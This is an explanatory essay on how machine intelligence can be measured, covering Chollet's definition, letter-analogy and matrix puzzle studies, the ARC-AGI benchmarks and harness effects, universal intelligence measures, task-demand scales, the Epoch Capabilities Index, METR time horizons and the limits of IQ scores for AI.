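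B's experience can exceed 1 because a slow learner may need the same information many times, and Chollet counts every repetition until the learner has absorbed it. The systems are equally skilled, but by this measure A is ten times as intelligent. The real gap would probably be wider, since two million games would cover most situations B could later face. If that lowered B's generalisation difficulty to 0.05, its result would fall to 0.01. If practice covered everything, then however well B played, the difficulty and the result would both be zero.

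The two definitions can give different results for a model that trains on most of the internet and then solves a new problem. Gignac and Szodorai would count this as intelligence, because they require only that the problem be new. Chollet would lower the model's score for any training relevant to the problem.

Gignac and Szodorai object that learning is only one of many abilities that make up intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker also doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence. Chollet presents his definition as useful for research, not as the one true definition.

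Nobody can apply the full formula directly, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for a task and developers rarely disclose everything a model has learned from. Researchers instead give models problems they hope the models haven't seen before.

### Familiar puzzles in unfamiliar alphabets

In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 could reason by analogy without any training on the task. In one of their puzzles, a b c d becomes a b c e, and the solver has to say what i j k l should become. Most people answer i j k m. Harder versions, for example, reverse the order of the letters or mix in irrelevant ones. GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 university students on most types.

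Damian Hodel and Jevin West, in *Response* (2023), gave GPT-3 versions of these puzzles with the alphabet in a different order, and the results made them doubt the original claim. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the original experiments and then altered the puzzles. They shuffled 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and showed the new alphabet with each puzzle. A solver who has grasped the rule "replace the last letter with the next one" should still manage with a new alphabet, while one who relies on similar puzzles in the training data should do much worse.

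On the simplest puzzles, people got 75 per cent right across all the alphabets, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-3, 35 for GPT-3.5 and 45 for GPT-4. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse on the altered alphabets and worst on the symbols. On the hardest puzzles, people and models all did badly with every alphabet. People got 26 per cent right and GPT-4 got 20.

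Lewis and Mitchell also altered Webb and colleagues' digit matrices, a text version of Raven's matrices. A typical matrix has the rows 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank. Lewis and Mitchell either moved the blank to a random position or replaced the digits with symbols, leaving out the puzzles that depend on numerical order.

| Share correct | Original | Blank moved | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
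| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 48% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

The symbols made little difference, which suggests that the models hadn't just memorised patterns of digits. Moving the blank lowered their scores by more than 30 points, even though GPT-4 could locate the blank in all nine positions. Language models learn by predicting what comes next, so they may do better when the blank is at the end than when it is in the middle.

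Mitchell argues more broadly that researchers should test AI systems for robustness as well as accuracy. GPT-4 scores about 10 points higher than people on the original matrices, but about 30 points lower when the blank is moved. A published comparison with humans can therefore depend on a detail of the format that hardly affects humans.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that a shuffled alphabet also tests counting, because the solver has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. Language models were known to be bad at counting. When GPT-4 could write and run its own code, it did about as well as people on a shuffled alphabet, and it used the code only to find the positions of letters. Its mistakes were also fairly similar to people's. Forty-six per cent of them followed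 a different but valid rule, compared with 39 per cent of the mistakes people made in Lewis and Mitchell's experiment.

However, Webb and colleagues changed more than GPT-4's access to code. They told it to give only the answer in the version without code, but let it reason at length first in the version with code. The extra reasoning may have helped as much as the code did. Lewis and Mitchell also asked their models to name the letter before or after a given one in the altered alphabets, and the models were usually right, so trouble finding letters probably doesn't explain failures on the simplest puzzles. Even so, GPT-4 solved puzzles in an alphabet that was almost certainly not in its training data, so it can't have depended entirely on similarity to familiar material.

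Webb and colleagues are also right that most tasks need several abilities, and that we can't tell from a failure which one is missing. Psychologists face the same problem with young children, who may fail a reasoning test because they didn't understand the instructions. A good variant changes the surface of a puzzle without requiring a new ability, but it is hard to be sure that a given variant does this.

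All these results are dated. Lewis and Mitchell excluded models trained specifically for reasoning, and no one seems to have published results on their variants for the leading models of 2025 and 2026. The closest evidence is patchy. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes puzzles that link the meanings of words to meaningless strings, on which Claude 3 matched people but two other models did not. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested small open models on letter puzzles in the normal alphabet. With two worked examples, the models mostly solved puzzles that required moving the last letter forward. When the first letter had to move back, a Gemma model got that letter right only 24 per cent of the time.

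A high score on Lewis and Mitchell's puzzles would be weaker evidence of learning ability now than in 2024. They put the puzzles and results online, so the puzzles may no longer be new to a model.

### The ARC puzzles

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles, first released in 2019, with this problem in mind. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the test-taker has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need no language or schooling, only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the assumption that objects don't suddenly vanish. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the official test uses secret puzzles.

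The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, gives the early history in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry in 2024 reached about 54 per cent. In March 2025 the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people about five minutes each, compared with 30 seconds for the earlier ones. That year's contest winner scored 24 per cent. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol was above 90 per cent, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. The contests limit computing power, so that score is not directly comparable with the contest winner's 24 per cent.

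Systems with very different resources can get similar scores on these puzzles, as one would expect from Chollet's definition. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) mentions a system with only 76,000 parameters that solved 20 to 34 per cent of ARC-AGI-1, and one with 7 million that solved 45 per cent, whereas leading language models have billions. Case and Danger report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that a program with no neural network scored 13 per cent on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. That low cost doesn't make the program intelligent in Chollet's sense, because people wrote its pattern detectors by hand, and he would count them as prior knowledge.

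The foundation believes that training on similar puzzles has weakened the first two versions of the test. A developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The model then needs to adapt much less to solve the secret puzzles, even though it has never seen them.

The foundation cites a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think as evidence. The ARC files represent colours as numbers, and the model's reasoning used the correct numbers for green and magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. This shows that the model's training data included information about the puzzles, but not how much that information helped. Public ARC puzzles have been online since 2019, and the model could have learned the colour code from ordinary web pages without practising on a million puzzles.

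### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static grids with 135 small video games. The player sees a coloured grid, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to discover what these actions do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. The foundation keeps 110 of the games private, and it designed those games to differ from the 25 public ones.

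The foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. Ten people tried each game without having seen it before, and the game qualified if at least two of them finished it, so the average person might not finish them all.

The score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with a fairly good human player:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

A model that finishes a level in twice as many actions as the human gets 25 per cent for it, so a total of 30 per cent doesn't mean the model finished 30 per cent of the games. There is no penalty for thinking between moves or for using knowledge from training. The score accounts for the experience a model uses inside the game but leaves out prior knowledge, which Chollet's denominator also includes. The foundation relies on the novelty of the games to limit how much that knowledge helps.

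When the benchmark came out, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. That improvement came within six months. In the table below, a harness is the software that shows the game to the model and sends the model's moves back to the game.

| 2026 | Model | Setup | Score |
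|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own harness | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The scoring scale has also changed slightly. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score at launch, 0.37 per cent. Scores were then measured against the second-best of ten human players. The foundation later switched to a player closer to the middle of those who finished the level, and its revised report lists Opus 4.6 first with 0.5 per cent.

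### A better memory

Part of the rise comes from how testers ran the models. The official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move. OpenAI's own harness kept it and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that Sol then finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first on the official leaderboard. But the rise from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent is nearly fivefold, not threefold as in OpenAI's title, so the two scores may not come from the same set of games.

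The comparison for GPT-6 Astra is cleaner because ARC Prize ran both setups itself for *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. At medium reasoning effort, the adapter raised Astra's score from 38.6 to 98.4 per cent.

Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, considers general settings fair if they are available to every customer, but not software made for the benchmark. The foundation has good evidence for his objection to such software. Researchers at Duke University studied three of the public games and then built a harness that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game, but left it at 0 on another. The researchers had put their own strategies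 into the harness, and these worked only on games they suited.

Keeping a model's reasoning is different, because doing so gives the model no hints about any game. People taking the test also remembered what they had been thinking a minute earlier, so 99.9 per cent is arguably the fairer figure to compare with their scores. It is a poor figure to compare with the 0.5 per cent that Opus 4.6 scored at launch without these features. Still, better memory can't account for the whole improvement, since Astra scored 62.7 per cent without the Provider Adapter.

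### Practice with similar games

Targeted training might explain some of the rest. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. A developer could make similar games and reward a model for exploring them well, without seeing the benchmark's private games. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether this happened.

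Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. It couldn't have learned them by playing, so it either recognised a familiar type of game or made a very good guess from the opening picture. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this fits training on similar games, though his results don't show what data Anthropic used.

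ARC Prize credits Opus 5's lead to better reasoning, and this explanation also has some merit. Familiarity with puzzle games can suggest what to try, but each private game has its own rules. Astra finished 96 per cent of the levels in fewer actions than the median human tester. It wrote down the mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of the game. This is learning by any ordinary standard, even if the model had practised learning games beforehand.

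ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for about five years, ARC-AGI-2 for less than a year and a half, and ARC-AGI-3 for about six months. This pattern could mean that models were quickly becoming better general learners, or that developers were getting faster at preparing models for each new format. GPT-5.6 Sol's results give some support to the second explanation. It scored above 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8 per cent on the official version of ARC-AGI-3, though the loss of its reasoning between moves clearly exaggerated the drop.

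### Practice in people

Human scores also depend on practice. Gignac and Szodorai describe two students who trained themselves to repeat long strings of digits. Most adults can repeat about seven. After about 250 hours of practice, the students could repeat 68 and 82, and one of them later reached 106. These gains don't show a comparable rise in intelligence. In another study, people who practised with digits got no better at remembering letters, and those who practised with digits on a screen got no better at remembering spoken digits.

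Practice also makes Raven's matrices easier, and there is evidence that schooling raises intelligence itself to some extent, though perhaps only for some groups. Vocabulary tests meet the requirement of novelty even less, because nobody can work out the meaning of "ambiguous" without having met the word. Yet Gignac and Szodorai count vocabulary as part of intelligence and use a question about that word as an example of good scoring. A strict ban on learned material would exclude much of a normal IQ test.

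These tests still work for people because most test-takers have had little practice with the puzzles and roughly similar schooling. Differences in their scores therefore reflect more than practice and schooling. Language models have no such common background. One developer may have trained its model on a million matrix puzzles and another on none, and you couldn't tell from their scores alone.

It is also unclear what would count as novel for a system that has trained on most public text. A new question may belong to a familiar type, and even a new type may follow familiar rules. For example, Webb and colleagues point out that GPT-3 can't have seen the digit matrices, because they designed the task from scratch. But they built the matrices from rules that other researchers had identified in Raven's test. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) still treats it as an open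 question how success on the matrices relates to human reasoning. Gignac and Szodorai's strictest standard is that the test-taker shouldn't even know the type of question. That would rule out almost every published test for a language model, and for anyone who has worked through a book of IQ puzzles.

The ARC Prize Foundation argues that AI reasoning works only in areas where the model has enough knowledge, whereas human reasoning has no such limit. This contrast seems too strong because, as Webb and colleagues note, people's ability to use analogies also varies greatly with their expertise in the subject. For example, a chemist and a lawyer of equal intelligence will not reason equally well about why a chemical reaction failed.

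Whether training on similar tasks should count against a model depends on what the model learned from it. Chollet wants to control for knowledge about the world, such as how objects move, but he regards strategies for learning as part of intelligence. If a model trains on a million games and learns many common game rules, its high score on the next game mostly reflects acquired skill. If it gets better at forming and testing hypotheses, it has become a better learner. This improvement should carry over to tasks unlike games, such as mastering an unfamiliar programming language from its manual. Ning's results suggest that some of Opus 5's improvement didn't carry over even to other puzzle games.

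## Measures of machine ability that do not use human norms

In February 2011, after IBM's Watson had won the quiz show Jeopardy!, the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to let psychologists measure a computer's IQ. He doubted that anyone would soon accept. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that a program written as a student project had already done well on IQ tests in 2003. The program had about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words. It looked for simple patterns in series such as 7 10 13 16, and was scored as if it had guessed randomly on question types it couldn't handle. It still beat the human average of 100 on some tests.

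Nobody thought this program was intelligent. Psychologists could have made a test from questions it would fail, but Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compare such a test to a CAPTCHA, the distorted letters websites use to keep out bots. A CAPTCHA tells people and machines apart without measuring intelligence, and its makers have to replace it whenever machines learn to pass it.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also object that machines have no reference group. A programmer can build a machine with almost any behaviour, including one that solves hard questions and fails easy ones, so there is no average machine. The difficulty of a question therefore has to be determined from the question itself, not from how many test-takers get it right. They wanted a universal test that would work for people, animals and machines of every kind.

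### Reward in every environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence without reference to human ability, as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards. In one example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. An intelligent agent would guess one head every time, but would change its guess if it found that the coins were biased.

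The full measure adds up an agent's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so it measures how complex the environment is. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it, while a random string of the same length has a very high K. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could produce, and each extra bit of K halves an environment's weight in the sum.

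By this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue has very low intelligence, because chess is only one environment and a fairly complex one. A crude program that mostly repeats whatever has worked so far would score higher. Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score, but they suggest people might not do much better than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for information from the senses.

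They base the weights on Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data. The simplest continuation of the series 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, which IQ tests count as correct, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the series and gives 58 as the fifth term. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. There is good reason to be sceptical of that appeal, because IQ puzzles have simple rules by design, which doesn't show that an agent will face mostly simple situations.

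Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because the sum is infinite and K, like the program lengths in Chollet's formula, is uncomputable. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, but some of those may run forever, and there is no general method for determining which ones will eventually stop. Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on a random sample of programs instead, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) develops a practical version. Sampling avoids the infinite sum, but testers still have to choose the language of the programs.

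### The choice of reference machine

This language is called the reference machine. It determines how long each program is, and therefore how much each environment counts. Suppose the shortest programs for two environments are 2 and 5 bits long on one reference machine. Their weights are then 0.25 and 0.03125. On another machine, the lengths and therefore the weights could be swapped.

| | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score | Score with weights swapped |
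|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.231 | 0.078 |
| Agent B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.181 | 0.269 |

With the first machine, A scores 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.03125 × 0.2 = 0.231 and ranks as the more intelligent agent. B scores much higher than A with the second machine, although neither agent's behavior has changed.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged the problem. In partial defence, they pointed out that a translator can convert programs from one machine to another, so K changes by at most the length of the translator. But the weights depend exponentially on K. A 3-bit difference, which is enough for the example, changes a weight by a factor of 8, and a 20-bit difference changes it by a factor of about a million. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

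Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how large the effect can be. They constructed reference machines that give almost all the weight to one environment. In this environment, the agent receives rewards normally while it follows a chosen routine, but receives none after it deviates. Any routine that a computer can carry out, including "do nothing", therefore gets nearly the highest possible score on some reference machine. Conversely, AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest score on one machine, can score close to zero on another where the best agents score close to 1. Leike and Hutter called the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, "entirely subjective".

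These reference machines are artificial, as Leike and Hutter say, so the result doesn't show that every sensible choice of machine leads to a different ranking. But nobody has found a satisfactory way to define which machines are natural. One could require that a reference machine have a short translator to some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard.

Leike and Hutter prove that, if all computable environments count, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. Whenever two agents would act differently, some environment rewards the first agent's action forever and never rewards the second's. Even a superintelligence would do worse than a thermostat in some environments. Any claim that one system is more intelligent than another therefore depends on which environments count and how much weight each gets.

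### Difficulty in bits

Hernández-Orallo's tests apply the same mathematics to a smaller problem, continuing a sequence. In his 1998 C-test, the difficulty of a sequence was roughly the number of instructions in the shortest program that generates it. He used sequences with difficulties from 7 to 14, which seemed right for people, and in an informal study people's scores correlated strongly with their IQ test scores. But the student's program from 2003 scored slightly better than people on the C-test too, so a precise definition of difficulty is not enough to make a test measure intelligence.

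Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, presents a new version that uses a small language model as the reference machine. This model sees the start of a sequence and a hint in plain English, and then has to continue the sequence. The difficulty is:

difficulty = bits in the cheapest hint that works + log₂(number of tokens processed)

Language models read and write text in pieces called tokens. A model gives every possible next token a probability p, and the token contains −log₂ p bits of information. A token with a probability of one half contains 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 contains about 10. The sequence H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, N is puzzling until someone mentions chemical elements, a hint that contains few bits. Each extra bit of difficulty doubles the effort needed to search for a solution.

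A sequence qualifies only if no other rule of similar complexity continues it differently. The sequence a, b, b, c, c does not qualify, because the next letter is c if the rule is one a, two b's and three c's, but d if every letter after a appears twice.

The method lets a weak model set puzzles for a much stronger one, because checking a hint is easier than finding it. Of 151 generated puzzles, 51 passed every check with Qwen3-14B, and 12 other models then tried to solve them. Difficulty correlated with success at −0.79, but the number of bits in the visible part of the sequence explains part of this, since it already correlated with success at −0.68. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the 12, had an estimated one-in-three chance of success at a difficulty of 190 bits. The hardest puzzle had a difficulty of 380 bits, so better models still have room to improve, though few of the puzzles are that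 hard.

The results still depend on the reference machine. Hernández-Orallo repeated the analysis with Phi-4, another small model, in place of Qwen3-14B. With Qwen3-14B, his fitted curves imply that Claude Haiku 4.5 solves half of the puzzles at about 87 bits and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at about 77. With Phi-4, the figures are about 78 and 98 respectively, so the two models' ranking reverses, as it does for agents A and B in the example. The reversal could be partly due to chance, because the two analyses used different selections of puzzles and only 38 qualified with Phi-4.

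Human culture affects every score on this test, even though no person took it. "The kings and queens of England" counts as a simple hint for a model trained on a lot of English, though it would be a very long program in a minimal computer language. Hernández-Orallo wants the test to count shared knowledge in this way, and he admits that it favours English and Western culture. The results support claims about how complex a pattern a model can find in a sequence, with complexity measured using a particular language model. They don't yet cover games or other tasks in which a system has to act.

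### Compression and prediction

SuperARC, a test by Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues, also uses sequences, measuring how well a model can predict or generate short ones and work out the mechanism behind them. According to King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence*, the test is based on a definition of intelligence as recursive compression, which means condensing information repeatedly to reveal deeper patterns. The university also says that Zenil's team proves that compression and prediction are equivalent.

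The better a system predicts a string, the fewer bits it needs to store it. Take a string of 1,000 digits that alternates between 0 and 1. A predictor that has not found the pattern gives each digit a probability of one half, so each digit takes 1 bit and the string takes 1,000. A predictor that has found the pattern might give each correct digit a probability of 0.99, which reduces the total to about 15 bits. In an interview for Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil says that science works the same way, turning long records of the planets' positions into a short model.

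King's College London reports that leading models did badly and are still far from general intelligence or superintelligence. According to the interview, newer models did worse than their predecessors, which Zenil attributes to developers optimising models for human-centred tests. Hernández-Orallo says that when a model had to give the pattern behind a sequence, it mostly returned the equivalent of "print the sequence". That answer is correct for a short random string, which has no shorter description, but it is a failure if the sequence has a pattern.

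Hernández-Orallo's criticisms of SuperARC are reasonable, though he has a rival test to promote. SuperARC uses a fixed set of mostly binary strings and doesn't exclude those with more than one sensible continuation. On his own test, where models can use what they know about the world, models that score higher on other benchmarks generally do better. The decline in newer models' SuperARC scores may therefore be specific to bare strings of digits, and it is weak evidence that the models have become less intelligent.

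Compression and prediction are mathematically equivalent, but treating either as intelligence is a choice. A system could forecast the weather perfectly without being able to plan a picnic. Legg and Hutter's definition, by contrast, requires an agent to act. Zenil chose to test abilities that are useful in science, which he calls "the pinnacle of human intelligence". The scores don't depend on human norms, but his choice of abilities reflects a human ideal.

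Zenil also describes a superintelligence as perfectly predicting whatever can be predicted. No computer program can meet this standard. For any program that always gives a prediction for the next digit of a binary sequence, someone can write a second program that runs the first and outputs the opposite digit. The second program's sequence follows a definite rule, but the first program gets every digit wrong. Failing to meet the standard is therefore little evidence of whether a machine exceeds people.

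### Rating what a task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2025) also bases difficulty on the task, but uses written descriptions instead of program lengths. It rates each task on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the task is and how long it takes.

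In one well-known puzzle, Sally puts her marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The test-taker must say where Sally will look for the marble. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with ratings agreed on by five people. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50 per cent chance of success, if the task demands nothing else at a higher level. For example, Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences.

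Unlike an average mark, this measure of ability doesn't depend on how many questions the test has at each level. Llama answered 62 per cent of the relevant science questions correctly. If the testers included every level-5 question 500 times, its mark would drop below 40 per cent, but its ability would stay at 4.3, because its success rate at each level would be the same. Adding new models to the study wouldn't change the 4.3 either, whereas a general factor can change whenever the sample of models does.

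The resulting profile of abilities helps to explain failures. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is too low, even though its average ability is higher than the average demand. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models and found that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while reasoning improved in models that reason at length before answering. They also used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer a particular question correctly. On new kinds of task, these predictions were considerably better than those of systems that worked directly from the text of the question.

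A demand profile therefore supports claims about which tasks a model can probably do, but not about its rank among people. The scales are still human products. Their designers started from research on people and animals, dropped abilities such as working memory that they thought uninformative for AI, and described each level in words that people could apply. The designers also defined a task's length by the time a fully competent person would need. They say that questions at level 7 or 8 could extend the test to stronger systems, but someone would first have to describe what such a question demands, which may be hard if no person can answer it.

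### Models and benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, takes its scale from the models and benchmarks themselves. Epoch AI created it because models quickly reach the top of a benchmark, and older and newer models have often taken different ones. The method, which Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. It relies on item response theory, a statistical method from human testing. In its usual form, the expected score is:

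score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a measures how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

Suppose that a is 1 for two benchmarks, one easy and one hard. An old model has taken only the easy benchmark and scores 50 per cent. A middle model scores 88 per cent on the easy benchmark, which puts it 2 units above the old model, and 50 per cent on the hard one. A new model has taken only the hard benchmark and scores 73 per cent, so it is 1 unit above the middle model and 3 above the old one. We can therefore compare the old and new models even though they have no benchmark in common. We can also predict that the new model would score about 95 per cent on the easy benchmark, which someone could check.

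*Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Epoch AI converts these units into index points by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and placing all other models relative to these two. GPT-4 scores about 126. In September 2026, Epoch AI's page on GPT-6 Astra listed that model's score as 167, the highest at the time. Astra was 17 points above GPT-5, slightly less than the 20-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

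Unlike an ability on the demand scales, an ECI score depends on the other models and benchmarks in the calculation. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in one of Epoch AI's tables and 142.7 in a later one. This change is tiny, but it would probably be larger if Epoch AI chose very different benchmarks. The current ones cover coding, maths, knowledge, writing and agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps on its own.

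People write the questions and choose the benchmarks for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but nobody has worked out where a person would fall on it. The ECI is good evidence that Astra is more capable than GPT-5 on the kinds of task that AI developers care about, but it doesn't show how either model compares with a human. To find that out, Epoch AI would need people to take the same benchmarks.

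### Tasks measured in human time

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time as its unit of measurement. It estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, many of them in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes to finish a task that takes people two hours.

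The horizon comes from a curve of success rate against task length. Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours, meaning that it completes half of four-hour tasks, and that its odds of success halve whenever a task becomes twice as long. It then completes 33 per cent of eight-hour tasks and 80 per cent of one-hour tasks. Someone who needs it to succeed 80 per cent of the time can rely on it only for tasks of up to an hour.

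| Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Two months later, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May 2026 it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the measure currently can't rank the strongest models.

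The horizon also depends on whom METR times. If people who already knew the software finished every task in half the time, every model's horizon would halve. A task can take a long time because it is tedious rather than difficult. The measure is evidence that a model can do half of the tasks of a certain length and kind, but not that it could replace a person for 16 hours in another job, where the work may be harder to check or may require dealing with other people.

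METR measures the length of a task by how long people take to do it, or by a good estimate of how long they would take. A task that no person could ever complete has no length on this scale, so a machine's ability to do it can't count towards its time horizon. Horsepower also began as a comparison, with horses, but it can describe engines far stronger than any horse because engineers can measure power without one.

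## What "more intelligent than any human" can mean

An IQ score is a rank among people, not a measure of a physical quantity like horsepower. Once a machine outranks everyone, further improvement can't raise its rank.

### Where the IQ scale ends

If the bell curve holds at the extremes, about 1 person in 32,000 has an IQ above 160, and 1 in 3.5 million has one above 175. Only 1 in 8 billion, roughly the population of the world, would score above 195. An IQ above 200 would occur once in about 76 billion people, more than nine times the present population.

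In practice the scale ends much earlier. A reference sample of 2,000 people will usually include nobody above 160, so the publisher has no one to compare a higher score with. Test-makers also adjust scores to fit a bell curve, and nobody has checked that the curve describes the most able person in a billion.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that somebody has established that a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455, and asks, "then what?" IQ scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so this score is (6,455 − 100)/15, or about 424, standard deviations above the mean. If scores follow a bell curve, one person in 10³⁸⁹⁸⁰ would score higher.

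Bostrom's objection is more about prediction than rarity. An IQ of 130 is informative because we have data showing that people who score 130 are more likely than people who score 90 to excel at school and in demanding jobs. We have no such data for an IQ of 6,455, so we would have no idea what an AI with that score could do. We wouldn't even know whether it had as much general intelligence as a normal adult, because it might be little more than a set of special-purpose algorithms for answering intelligence test questions.

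The student program that beat the human average on some IQ tests in 2003 was a modest version of this. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) mentions a later system that Mandziuk and Zychowski designed specifically to solve IQ problems. It also argues that the tendency of newer AI systems to score higher doesn't prove that IQ tracks progress. Newer models usually train on more data, which may include more test-related material, so their scores could rise without any gain in other abilities.

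It would even be easy to manufacture a score of 6,455. Lott's extended scale gives three IQ points per puzzle, so a machine could reach that figure by solving about 2,140 puzzles. If none of them were harder than the original 35, the score would be evidence that the machine could solve many puzzles, but not that it was exceptionally intelligent.

Bostrom has the same doubt about the Elo ratings that rank chess players, and about newer tests meant for every kind of system. A superhuman score on any of them would not show what the system could achieve in the world. The demand scales of Zhou and colleagues partly address this doubt because they tie each ability to particular kinds of task, but they also stop at the hardest level anyone has described.

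### Order, equal steps and amounts

The problem remains without IQ, because people still talk about AI progress as if intelligence came in amounts. Whether that is justified depends on the type of scale used to measure intelligence.

Mineralogists rank hardness from 1 to 10 by which minerals scratch which others. This scale is ordinal, meaning that its numbers give only an order. Corundum, at 9, is about twice as hard as topaz, at 8, while diamond, at 10, is about four times as hard as corundum, according to an essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus. Celsius is an interval scale, on which every degree is the same difference in temperature, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C because the zero is arbitrary. Length has both equal steps and a true zero, so one plank can be twice as long as another.

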